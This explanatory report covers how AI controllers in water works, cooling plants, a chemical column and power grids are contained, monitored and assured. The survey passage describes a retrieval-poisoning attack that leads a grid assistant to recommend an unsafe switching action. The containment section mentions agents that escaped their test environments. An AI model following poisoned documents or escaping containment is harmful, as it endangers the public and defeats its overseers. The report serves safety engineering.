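# Safety, containment and assurance of AI systems that run infrastructure, food production and trade

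## What it means for an AI system to run infrastructure

Artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly helps run systems that people depend on, such as water works, power grids, aircraft, farms, markets and shipping, but the size of its role varies from site to site. One water company uses a program to forecast when a pump will fail, and a mechanic decides what to do about it. A wrong forecast there leads to an unnecessary repair. Another company lets a program adjust the amount of chlorine in drinking water every few minutes without anyone approving each change, so a wrong dose can reach people's taps.

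Most of the equipment at issue is operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment, unlike office IT, which handles documents, payments and e-mail. In its 2023 security guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts industrial plant, building automation, transport systems and card-reader door locks as OT. NIST's draft revision, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), is open for comment until 30 November and expands the coverage of water works, food and agriculture, freight rail and ships. Software for markets and purchasing is mostly not OT, since it moves money and orders rather than controlling physical equipment, but it raises the same question of how much a program may do unsupervised.

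### The layers of a control system

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. At a water works, a sensor measures how much chlorine remains in the water, a controller compares the reading with a target (the set point), and a dosing pump, the actuator, adds more or less chlorine to close the gap. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer dedicated to that kind of job. Engineers sort everything around the PLC into levels, usually with a scheme known as the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, used the Purdue model in their 2025 guidance on AI in OT to show where AI fits. Applied to a water works, the levels look roughly like this:

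| Layer | At a water works | What an AI could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices (level 0) | Chlorine analysers, flow meters, valves, dosing pumps | Little by itself; the readings serve as training data |
| Local controllers (level 1) | The PLC that holds the chlorine at its set point | Flag a reading that does not fit the others |
| Supervisory systems (level 2) | Control-room screens and the software behind them | Warn of failing equipment, or calculate new set points |
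| Site management (level 3) | The database of past readings, maintenance planning | Predict which pump needs repair, and advise on schedules |
| Business network (levels 4 and 5) | Purchasing, billing, reports to the regulator | Draft reports, sort inspection records, order chemicals |

CISA and its co-authors place predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mainly on the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

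The level at which an error enters matters a good deal. A PLC holds the chlorine at whatever set point it receives. If a program one level up calculates a bad set point, the PLC will accurately hold the chlorine at that wrong level, and the control-room screen will show the dose exactly on target.

### Advisory and closed-loop use

In advisory use a person carries out the AI's recommendation; in closed-loop use the AI's output acts directly. (Control engineers also call any loop with feedback "closed", including the plain PLC loop above, which may contain no AI at all. Here the term is only about who or what acts on the AI's output.)

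*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation for South Korea's state water company, describes work at the company's Hwaseong treatment works before and after it adopted AI. Operators used to test the raw water in a laboratory, compare the result with a reference table, and set the dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and settle, by hand. Responding to a sudden change in the river took them more than 30 minutes. The AI system reads the water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity in real time, sorts the water into one of ten types (including heavy rain and excess algae), predicts a dose with a statistical model, and sends the dose to the plant. For chlorine, other models predict how long the water will stay in the settling basin and how much chlorine will evaporate on the way.

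Shin describes eight treatment processes under this kind of control, with new calculations every one to five minutes. If all eight refresh at that pace, the plant produces between 2,300 and 11,500 outputs a day. Tokyo Metropolitan Government, in a summary of the works, lists 25 employees on two shifts in teams of four, and describes human involvement in the calculated chemical doses as minimal. Four people can watch trends and step in, but they cannot judge each output, so a rule that "a human stays in charge" provides much weaker oversight at this speed than it does for a weekly maintenance plan.

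An AI system that only gives advice can still cause harm, because people follow advice. *SoK*, a survey of AI security risks in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker corrupts a document that a power-grid assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure, and an operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it. The operator had full authority throughout but no independent way to check the advice. A water works would create the same gap if it removed its laboratory test on the grounds that the AI makes the test redundant.

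### Learned controllers and general-purpose agents

The programs at Hwaseong are learned controllers, which means their behaviour comes from training, and each does one narrow task. The methods Shin lists include random forests and nearest-neighbour models, which are standard statistical techniques and far smaller and simpler than a language model. Such a program can only take in a handful of readings and output a number, though that number can be badly wrong.

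A general-purpose AI agent is a system built on a large language model that plans, uses software tools and acts across many tasks. According to Thapa and colleagues, these agents differ from narrower systems because they adapt to context, combine very different sources of information and use external tools. An agent with access to the maintenance system might read a fault report, look up the manual, write a work order and e-mail the supplier. This flexibility also means that nobody can list all its possible outputs in advance. Developers usually build some randomness into language models as well, so the same request can produce two different answers. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a fixed formula.

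Learned controllers can in principle be tested, but the tests cover only some of the conditions they might meet. The conditions a system was designed and tested for are its operating domain. K-water trains its models on one to three years of data per process. That record will probably not include a flood that comes once in twenty years, and the training does not ensure that the model will respond sensibly to one.

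Some learned controllers stay fixed after training, while others keep learning. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a product launched in 2026 that sits on top of a utility's existing controls, learns from a year or two of past data, and then adapts continuously to new readings. Continuous adaptation is commercially appealing because plants change, but it means that the version running in June is no longer the one an engineer tested in March. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes a more cautious design for chemical plants. The learning only improves the existing recipe of set points, which conventional linear controllers still track, so an engineer can read the resulting strategy before anyone uses it.

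### What is in service and what is on trial

AI is already used for narrow closed-loop control of water treatment, at least in South Korea. The Hwaseong pilot was completed in April 2022, according to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*. Leaders of the American Water Works Association have since visited, and the association says AI controls the inlet valves, chemical dosing, filtration and energy use. The city of Daejeon announced full operation of automatic AI coagulant dosing at its Wolpyeong works from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*.

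It is less clear how many plants K-water has extended the system to. Shin lists 43 plants as established. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, treats the expansion to 43 plants as a projection and estimates that it would save about 9.5 billion won a year. At the exchange rate Shin uses, that is roughly $6.8 million, almost exactly the annual saving Shin presents as already achieved, so the two figures are probably the same estimate. It seems safest to treat the system's use at Hwaseong as well attested and the number of other plants as uncertain. Neither Shin nor Blue Dot Network reports the rate of dosing errors or operator overrides, which are the figures relevant to safety.

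Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* reports that in August 2024, after several months of in-house experiments, SK ecoplant said its AI would in future choose and execute settings without intervention at water treatment facilities and incinerators. Until then, the AI had only suggested settings to operators. Other projects are at an earlier stage. A Korean research institute demonstrated autonomous control of a purification process in a December 2025 trial, covered by Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*, and Busan Metropolitan City aims to complete its own AI works in 2029. In the United States, Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* describes tools already deployed across the country that inform operators but do not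 automate the plant.

In the water industry, most examples of general-purpose models are office work or plans. *Development of an Intelligent Standard Water Management Field Inspection and Testing Data* proposes a language model that reads inspection documents, followed by fixed rules that correct dates and remove duplicates. K-water and OpenAI agreed to explore a joint language model, whose uses might include AI-powered purification plants, but according to Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management*, they had yet to fully agree on the plans. Actual use may be wider than official projects suggest. Thapa and colleagues warn of "shadow AI", where staff consult a public chatbot about a fault or a piece of code and no one has reviewed the practice. If an engineer pastes a chatbot's code into a PLC, a general-purpose model's output is in use at level 1, even if the network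 diagram doesn't show it.

### Safety, security, containment and assurance

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a pump that can deliver far more chlorine than people can safely drink. A safe state is a condition in which equipment can remain without causing harm, and a safety function is an action that brings equipment to that state or keeps it there. At the water works, a separate analyser might measure chlorine at the outlet and stop the pump if the level exceeds a fixed limit.

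Stopping the pump alone is not safe, because any water still flowing would leave the works without disinfectant. The safety function also has to halt or divert the flow, and the town then relies on its reservoirs until they run low. Shutting down many other infrastructure systems is likewise safe only for a while, and sometimes not at all.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system responding correctly to its inputs. It includes the outlet analyser but not a wall around the chlorine store, which protects people without responding to anything. NIST describes a long-standing practice of keeping protection systems independent of ordinary control, with their own sensors, logic and valves, so that they still work if the controller fails. This practice is helpful for AI because the protection can work without anyone understanding the model.

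Cybersecurity protects information and systems against unauthorised access, change or disruption. Containment is narrower and restricts the AI system itself, through technical limits on what it can reach, change or spend that hold whatever the system tries to do. Thapa and colleagues use the related term "bounded deployment" for a combination of restricted permissions, isolation, the ability to undo changes, and human approval of certain steps. For a chlorine model, containment might mean permission to write one number, within a fixed range, and no network connection beyond the plant. An agent with tools is harder to contain because it can look for routes that its designers did not foresee, as some agents have done to leave their test environments.

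A system can easily have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the chlorine sensor is dirty and reads low. The contained model raises the dose, and containment holds because the model stays inside its permitted range and touches nothing else, but it still puts too much chlorine in the water for hours. Tightening the range would help only up to a point, because the limit has to allow the high doses the plant needs on bad days.

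Now suppose the model is excellent and the sensor is clean, but an intruder with remote access changes the set point after the model has sent it and feeds the old readings to the control-room screen. NIST lists both altered commands and false information to operators among the incidents that owners of operational technology should expect. A more accurate model would not have prevented this attack, and adding the model may have made the break-in easier. NIST's guidance for the water sector notes that internet-connected sensors and analytic software increase security risks, and a controller that needs a lot of data gives a utility reasons to install more of both.

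A third works might have no such trouble for years and still lack assurance. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence others can inspect, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A clean record is part of that evidence, but it is weak if no flood or sensor fault occurred in those years, and a regulator who cannot see the logs cannot use it as evidence. Water companies do not yet have a finished international guideline on AI. Blue Dot Network describes ISO 25288, which grew out of K-water's work, as at the final approval stage, but ISO's *Guideline for smart drinking water service management integrating AI technology* is a draft, and DIN's 2026 document of the same title gave 6 October 2026 as the end of public comment.

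### Why infrastructure is harder than office software

A waterworks runs day and night, so its operators can't always restart a system the way an office restarts a frozen program. NIST notes that owners of operational technology often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. If an AI model is faulty, the plant may have to keep using it or run without it until engineers can test and install a replacement.

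OT equipment also commonly stays in use for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office IT. Older devices may lack encryption, password protection or error logs, and some don't have enough spare memory to add them. The records an investigator would need after an AI-caused fault may therefore never have existed.

Control loops run on cycles lasting from milliseconds to minutes, and many need a response within a guaranteed time. A model in a distant data centre that usually replies quickly but occasionally has long delays may therefore be useless for controlling a valve, even if it is good enough for forecasting maintenance.

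An AI system that runs infrastructure can cause physical harm that is harder to reverse than many office errors. A clerk can restore a deleted file from a backup, but a utility cannot recall over-chlorinated water from several thousand kitchens, and returning the software to its previous version does not repair a burst main. Any check on the AI therefore has to act before the process reaches its safe limit, which requires knowing how fast the process moves and how long the sensors take to report a change.

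Finally, services depend on one another. In an example from NIST, a failed microwave link leaves a power company unable to monitor its grid. A large generator drops out, the imbalance spreads, and the resulting blackout stops water treatment and fuel pipelines. A waterworks that runs its AI in the cloud also depends on a telecom line and a data centre to dose chlorine. The usual safeguard is a fallback, either conventional automation or a manual procedure, that takes over when the AI is off. NIST recommends that operational technology be able to step down from full automation to partly manual and then fully manual operation. But a manual fallback works only if staff can carry it out. At a waterworks where AI has controlled dosing for five years, for example, someone must still know how to do the laboratory test. CISA and its co-authors warn that staff who rely on AI can lose such skills.

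## Cooling plants and a chemical column run by reinforcement learning

K-water has published the savings from its AI but little about what stops the AI when it goes wrong. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind have published more about such safeguards for cooling plants, as has the Japanese automation company Yokogawa for a distillation column at a chemical plant. Yokogawa's controller and the one DeepMind tried in commercial buildings both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, in reality or in a simulator, and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. For a cooling plant, the reward can be the negative of the energy used. Such a reward does not keep temperatures or pressures within safe limits, so engineers have to add the limits separately.

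### Cooling Google's data centres

A large cooling plant circulates cold water that picks up heat from the building. Chillers, which work like big refrigerators, and cooling towers then move the heat outdoors. Conventional plants follow hand-written rules that set how many machines run and the target temperature for each. The rules are reliable but coarse, because the best combination changes with the weather and the cooling load.

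In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, and data-centre staff decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that staff found the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out, and asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without their involvement. By August 2018 the system was applying settings itself at several data centres.

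Every five minutes, the system sends readings from thousands of sensors to the cloud, where neural networks predict how different combinations of settings will affect energy use. The system then picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies a set of safety constraints, and sends it back to the data centre.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Before any action reaches the equipment, the program discards actions whose effects it predicts with low confidence, and two checks, one in the cloud and one in the local control system, compare the chosen action with fixed constraints. While the AI is in control, the system monitors continuously for violations and maintains constant communication between the cloud and the plant. If the AI violates a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and the transfer is gradual so that the equipment's operation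 doesn't change abruptly. The old rules stay installed as a backup, and a human command always overrides the AI.

Google reports that the improvement grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months, measured as energy per unit of cooling and compared with the same data centres' record before AI control. That comparison is fairly weak, since equipment and operating habits may also have changed. Gamble and Gao say that Google deliberately limited the AI to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings as a result. This may be why the 30% figure is lower than the 40% for the advisory version, although the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing.

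### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran a stronger test outside Google a few years later. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* reports live trials with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, at a university's chiller plant and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

At each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The team had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. Under the AI, the plant used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. These are again the developers' own figures, since the researchers all worked for DeepMind, Google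 or Trane, but the design makes them more informative than a comparison with past years. Savings were smaller in hot weather with heavy loads, when the machines run near full capacity and there is little left to optimise.

The controller adjusts 12 settings, such as chiller temperatures between 40 and 52°F, pump flow and the number of cooling towers. Luo and colleagues divided its constraints into 59 on actions and 24 on later sensor readings. The program can guarantee the action constraints, such as a maximum temperature setting for a chiller, because it never generates an action that breaks one. It cannot guarantee the sensor constraints, because the water temperature in 15 minutes depends on the weather and the building as well as on the action.

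For these 24 constraints it relies on prediction. Ten neural networks, which differ in their random starting points, each forecast the reading. The program takes their average μ and their spread σ (the standard deviation), and keeps an action only if

μ + σ ≤ u,

where u is the limit. Suppose the limit is 45°F. A forecast of 44.2 with a spread of 0.5 passes, since the sum is 44.7. The same forecast with a spread of 1.0 fails, because the networks disagree too much. The rule makes the controller more cautious in unfamiliar conditions, but only if the networks actually disagree there. If all ten have learned the same error from the same data, the spread is small and the action passes.

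The controller also experimented on the live buildings. In 5% of cycles, or about 14 times a day, it chose an action that looked promising but uncertain, to learn from the result. The action still had to satisfy both sets of constraints. Experimenting this way is probably tolerable when a mistake usually just makes a room too warm, but one of the buildings contained a clinic.

Trane's rules controlled the cooling by default. The AI's commands took effect only after an operator flipped a switch, and control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce a permitted action. Engineers at either company could also switch the AI off if they disliked what it was doing. After an automatic or manual shutdown, a person had to switch it back on.

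The most instructive problem triggered none of these safeguards. Early versions of the model predicted energy use well but ignored the actions completely. The training data came from the rule-based controller, which hardly varied its settings, so the model could predict accurately from the weather and load alone. A standard accuracy test would have missed this fault. Luo and colleagues found it by comparing the model's predictions for specific changes, such as running one chiller instead of two, with what cooling engineers expected. A score based on many such comparisons then became the main criterion for deploying a new model. Part of the fix was to train only on data from days when the AI was in control, even though there was about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller.

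*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the evidence from the two buildings as live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because a program that forecasts energy use and picks the best option could also be predictive control, an older technique. Luo and colleagues, however, call their own algorithm similar to the one in the data centres. For safety, the label matters less than the lack of later data from the data centres. Gamble and Gao's performance data end in July 2018, and the later trials were in other buildings.

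### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The chemical plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of JSR Corporation until 2022. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Operators have to keep the liquid in the column near a target level, because fluctuations can spoil the product. They also have to use as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow can quickly disturb the balance. Conventional automation had not worked under these conditions, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

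Yokogawa and JSR chose this column because it still needed operators, who had been adjusting the valves about every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said the company did not want to replace automation that already worked, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 conference report that Yokogawa sponsored.

The AI sets the valve openings directly. That gives it a more immediate role than the cooling AI, which sets targets that ordinary controllers then pursue. Yokogawa therefore took more steps before letting it act:

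1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant, and the AI learned by trial and error there, with no experiments on the real column.
2. They compared its behaviour with past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and then with live data. If they could not explain a behaviour, they went back to training.
3. For six months operators read the AI's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.
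4. Only then did the AI control the valves, inside rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown still active. (An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold.)

Yokogawa (2022) reports that the AI then ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and that all the product met its specification. Sakura adds that nobody had to take over manually. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system after almost a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The announcement reports a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control, counting only the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. Sakura reported in 2026 that the system had run in routine production for more than four years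 without problems related to the model.

This is a long record by the standards of the field, but all the evidence comes from the vendor and its customer. None of these accounts reports how often an alarm sounded or an interlock acted. The accounts also differ on which model produced the record. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after the maintenance shutdown, while Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer case study, says a new and more stable version started in April 2022. If the case study is right, the 35-day trial tested an earlier version than the one that ran for the following year.

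According to the case study, operators were free to stop the AI and return to normal operation. During the 35 days, however, several of them telephoned a manager to ask whether they could, because the AI was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The column turned out not to need the stop, but in a faster process an operator who asks permission first could easily act too late.

### From action limits to fallback

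Most of these safeguards belong to a sequence that engineers could apply to almost any learned controller: limits on the permitted actions, a check before execution, a monitor during operation, and a fallback.

Limits on actions are the easiest to guarantee. They can restrict how fast a setting changes as well as its range. But harm depends on the state of the plant, so a valve position that is safe at one time may overflow a tank at another. The limits are also hard to specify. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to write out every rule in advance. Some of their rules contradicted one another and left the AI with no permitted action. Others forbade things that the old controller did routinely.

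Repeating the check locally before execution, as Google's local control system does, catches a command that a software bug or an intruder altered on its way from the cloud. It doesn't catch a missing rule if the same people wrote the lists for both checks and left the rule out of each.

A runtime monitor tracks the plant's behavior during operation. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the plant while a much simpler backup controller is on standby. A small decision program switches to the backup when the plant approaches a state from which the backup could no longer recover. Engineers then need to verify the backup and the decision program, but not the complex controller. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft systems, describes this approach as run-time assurance.

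Choosing when to switch is the hard part. Suppose a tank's level rises 2 cm a second and its inlet valve takes 10 seconds to close. If water enters at the full rate until the valve is shut, the level rises another 20 cm after the command, so the monitor must act at least 20 cm below the limit. A sensor that lags by three seconds and a monitor that checks once a second can add another four seconds, or 8 cm, which brings the margin to 28 cm. The calculation should use the fastest rise the pipes allow, not the usual one, and someone has to redo it when the plant gets a bigger pump.

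The same calculation shows why the monitor must check the tank more often than the AI acts. In five minutes, the length of one cycle in the cooling systems, the level in this tank would rise six metres.

By this measure, the published cooling systems fall a little short of Simplex. Both return control to the rules after the AI has violated a constraint, whereas Simplex requires the switch before the system reaches a dangerous limit. The difference is harmless if the constraints are well inside the limits that would damage equipment or harm people, which seems likely for chilled water. But much of the safety argument then depends on the size of that margin, which neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues publish.

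A monitor can also detect only what its rules describe. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor on a pedestrian-detecting neural network in a driving simulator. The rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times without any error signal, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, although with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

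In both missed cases, the network had classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, and no rule covered that error. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the network must not classify a real pedestrian as a statue. This rule can be checked directly only in a simulator, where the object's identity is known. A car on the road would need another sensor to identify the object. Industrial monitors face the same problem whenever they depend on the sensor that led to the AI's error.

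The last safeguard is a fallback to the earlier method of control. The cooling plants can return to the rules that had run them for years. At the Yokkaichi column, conventional automation never managed those two valves. ENEOS Materials staff describe the fallback as returning to normal operation of the control system, but for these valves that meant operators adjusting them every 15 minutes. After four years of AI control, the operators may be out of practice.

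### Hazard studies and protection layers

Process engineers look for missing rules with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of designers, operators and safety specialists goes through the plant one section at a time, combining a short list of guide words ("no", "more", "less", "reverse", "late") with flow, level, pressure and temperature. For "more level" in a tank, the team asks what could cause it, what would happen next and what already prevents it. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of study and the allocation of safety integrity levels as the core methods of traditional functional safety.

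The method suits AI well in one respect, because the team begins with a physical deviation, such as an overflowing tank, and lists it whether a stuck valve or a neural network caused it. It suits AI less well where harm comes from a combination of deviations, because teams usually consider one at a time and draw on experience of how people run the plant. The staff at Yokkaichi say that the AI can operate both valves at once and a person cannot.

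For each serious hazard, engineers then count the independent protection layers. A tank might have an alarm that prompts an operator, an automatic shut-off with its own sensor and valve, and an overflow basin. A layer counts only if it can stop the accident by itself and does not depend on another layer or on whatever started the accident. Engineers can multiply the layers' failure probabilities, provided no common cause can disable several layers at once.

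IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), using different measures for functions that rarely have to act and functions that act often or continuously:

| Level | Rarely called on: fails on | Often or continuously in use: dangerous failures per hour |
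|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 demand in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act, and "rarely" means at most once a year. A SIL applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. It also includes requirements for how engineers design, test and maintain the function, so a low failure rate alone is not enough to meet it.

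Ordinary control systems normally have no SIL. IEC 61511 does not let engineers assume that such a system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, however good it seems to be. A year has 8,760 hours, so a controller with that credit fails 8,760 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.09 times a year, or about once in 11 years. Suppose that each failure would cause a serious accident if nothing intervened, and that the company tolerates one such accident in 100,000 years, which is 10⁻⁵ a year. The protection may then fail on at most

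10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.0876 ≈ 0.000114

of demands, or about 1 in 9,000. That falls at the demanding end of SIL 3. A company would usually prefer to add another layer. If a relief valve or an overflow basin fails on only 1 demand in 100, the automatic shut-off needs to achieve about 1 in 88, which SIL 1 covers.

The figure of 10⁻⁵ an hour is a limit on the credit that can be claimed for a controller, not evidence that a learned controller is that reliable. That rate corresponds to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and four trouble-free years at Yokkaichi come to about 35,000 hours.

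### Does separate protection make the controller's quality irrelevant?

Some engineers would conclude from this arithmetic that the AI hardly matters. The shut-off responds to the level in the tank and works the same way whether the controller is a neural network or a human operator. A company can replace the network without changing the safety function. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that they were not worried about AI control, because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could always stop the AI. Sakura was more careful, and his key principle was that the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

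The argument is largely right about what happens inside the network. But the accident rate depends on how often demands occur as well as how often the protection system fails to meet them, and the controller determines how often they occur. Suppose a new AI makes dangerous deviations ten times as frequent, 0.88 a year instead of 0.09. The same shut-off, failing on 1 demand in 9,000, now allows an accident about every 10,000 years instead of every 100,000. If demands rose above one a year, engineers would also have to judge the function by the stricter per-hour column of the table.

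An AI that saves energy can increase demands on safety systems, because the setting that uses the least energy is often right next to a limit. Luo and colleagues describe their controller trying to raise the chilled water temperature towards its 45°F ceiling. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so the controller set the chiller to 47°F to get a true 45°F. This saved energy but used up the accidental margin that the faulty sensor had provided. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same command would put the water 2°F over the limit until the AI adjusted. An AI can also reduce demands by keeping a process steadier than people do, which is plausible at Yokkaichi, where the model holds the level within 5% of its target. Operators could check whether demands rose or fell by comparing trips and alarms before and after the AI was introduced.

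The argument also holds only if the AI cannot alter the protection. A shut-off is no longer separate if the AI, or someone who has taken over its account, can change the trip level or switch the shut-off to maintenance mode. Yokogawa connects its AI to the plant's main control system, which also contains interlocks and works with the emergency shutdown equipment. This arrangement may be sound, but the public descriptions do not list which values the AI is allowed to write through that connection. For the column, it should be allowed to write only two valve positions.

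A company protects only against the hazards it has listed. Chillers wear out if they switch on and off too often, so Luo and colleagues required at least two hours between switches and used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers ran. If nobody had mentioned wear, an AI that minimised energy use might have cycled the chillers every few minutes without breaking any temperature limit, so alarms and other protection against overheating would not have helped. A better controller can make such surprises rarer.

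The quality of the controller still matters when there is a good protection system, though less than it would without one. A company that wants to rely on the separation between the two has to measure how often the protection system is called on to act, restrict what the AI can write, and repeat the hazard study to account for the AI's behaviour.

### AI inside, beside and behind the safety function

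The established functional-safety standards offer little help with the AI itself. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report with the number TR 5469, notes that mature standards in the field do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. As a technical report it describes methods and sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A scale of usage levels makes this more precise. Applied to the tank, the levels look like this:

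| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A neural network decides when to shut the inlet valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no decisions | A model checks whether the level sensor is healthy |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the shut-off program |
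| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decision | An AI tool suggests test cases for engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the shut-off has to act |
| D | Outside it, with no effect because of strict separation | A model on an isolated computer forecasts demand for water |

ISO/IEC's example for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, so the column at Yokkaichi and the cooling plants probably belong there. A company that claims level D for a controller would have to show that the AI cannot affect the safety function at all. The tank calculation suggests that this is difficult for any controller that moves a valve.

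The other half of the scheme sorts the technology by how well engineers can assure it. Class I covers AI that they can develop and review with existing functional-safety standards, such as a simple formula whose behaviour they fully understand. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can still identify the properties the AI needs and ways to achieve them, such as extra testing or redundancy. Class III covers AI for which they cannot do this. The same neural network might therefore be acceptable at level C but unacceptable at level A1. ISO/IEC also describes protective measures for AI, including mechanisms that detect trouble and switch to another controller, and supervision functions that keep behaviour within safe limits, an approach close to Simplex.

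ISO/IEC also warns that continued learning undermines earlier testing. The cooling controller in the building trials retrained every day on all the data so far, but the rules around it did not change with the retraining, so a reviewer could reasonably concentrate on those rules. ENEOS Materials has a simpler position, since its staff say they can return to the current model if a new one fails.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor series, TS 22440. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for the guidance in Part 2, keeps the same three uses of AI and adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. A joint working group of specialists in AI and functional safety is drafting it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April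 2026. Committee drafts need further approval before publication, and their text can change.

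## AI in power-grid control rooms

A chemical plant can usually shut down safely when its controls fail, but a power grid can't, because a shutdown is the accident its operators are trying to prevent. Whoever takes over from a faulty AI has to keep the grid running, sometimes with very little time to work out what went wrong.

### What operators do, and the N-1 rule

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar farms to towns and factories. Operators in its control room watch the voltage at each substation, the load on each line, and the frequency, which falls when demand exceeds generation. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and protective equipment disconnects it. Power spreads over all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so operators can't choose which line it takes. They can pay power stations to produce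 more or less, which is called redispatch. They can also change how lines connect inside a substation, which alters the paths and costs almost nothing.

Grid operators' basic safety rule is N-1, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose three lines feed a town that has no power station. Lines A and B can each carry 100 megawatts (MW), and line C can carry 140 MW. The lines are otherwise alike, so the power divides equally among those in service.

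If the town uses 210 MW, each line carries 70 MW and the control-room screen shows no problem. But if C fails, A and B carry 105 MW each, which overloads both. When one of them disconnects, the last line gets all 210 MW and disconnects too, and the town loses power. To meet the rule, half the demand must fit on a 100 MW line, so C's extra capacity doesn't help, and the three lines can safely deliver only 200 MW even though their ratings add up to 340 MW.

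Lines can often carry more than their normal rating for a short time. If A and B could each take 115 MW for 15 minutes, the operator could accept 210 MW, provided there was a plan to cut 10 MW within that time. After the first loss, the operator also has to prepare for the next one. Much of the work in a control room is this kind of preparation, and most AI research on grids addresses it.

### Competitions on simulated grids

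Nobody can let a program learn by trial and error on a live grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that RTE, the French transmission operator, started the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions to encourage research in simulation. The competitions ran from 2019 to 2023. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes a first grid with 20 lines and 5 generators, and a 2020 grid with 59 lines and 22 generators.

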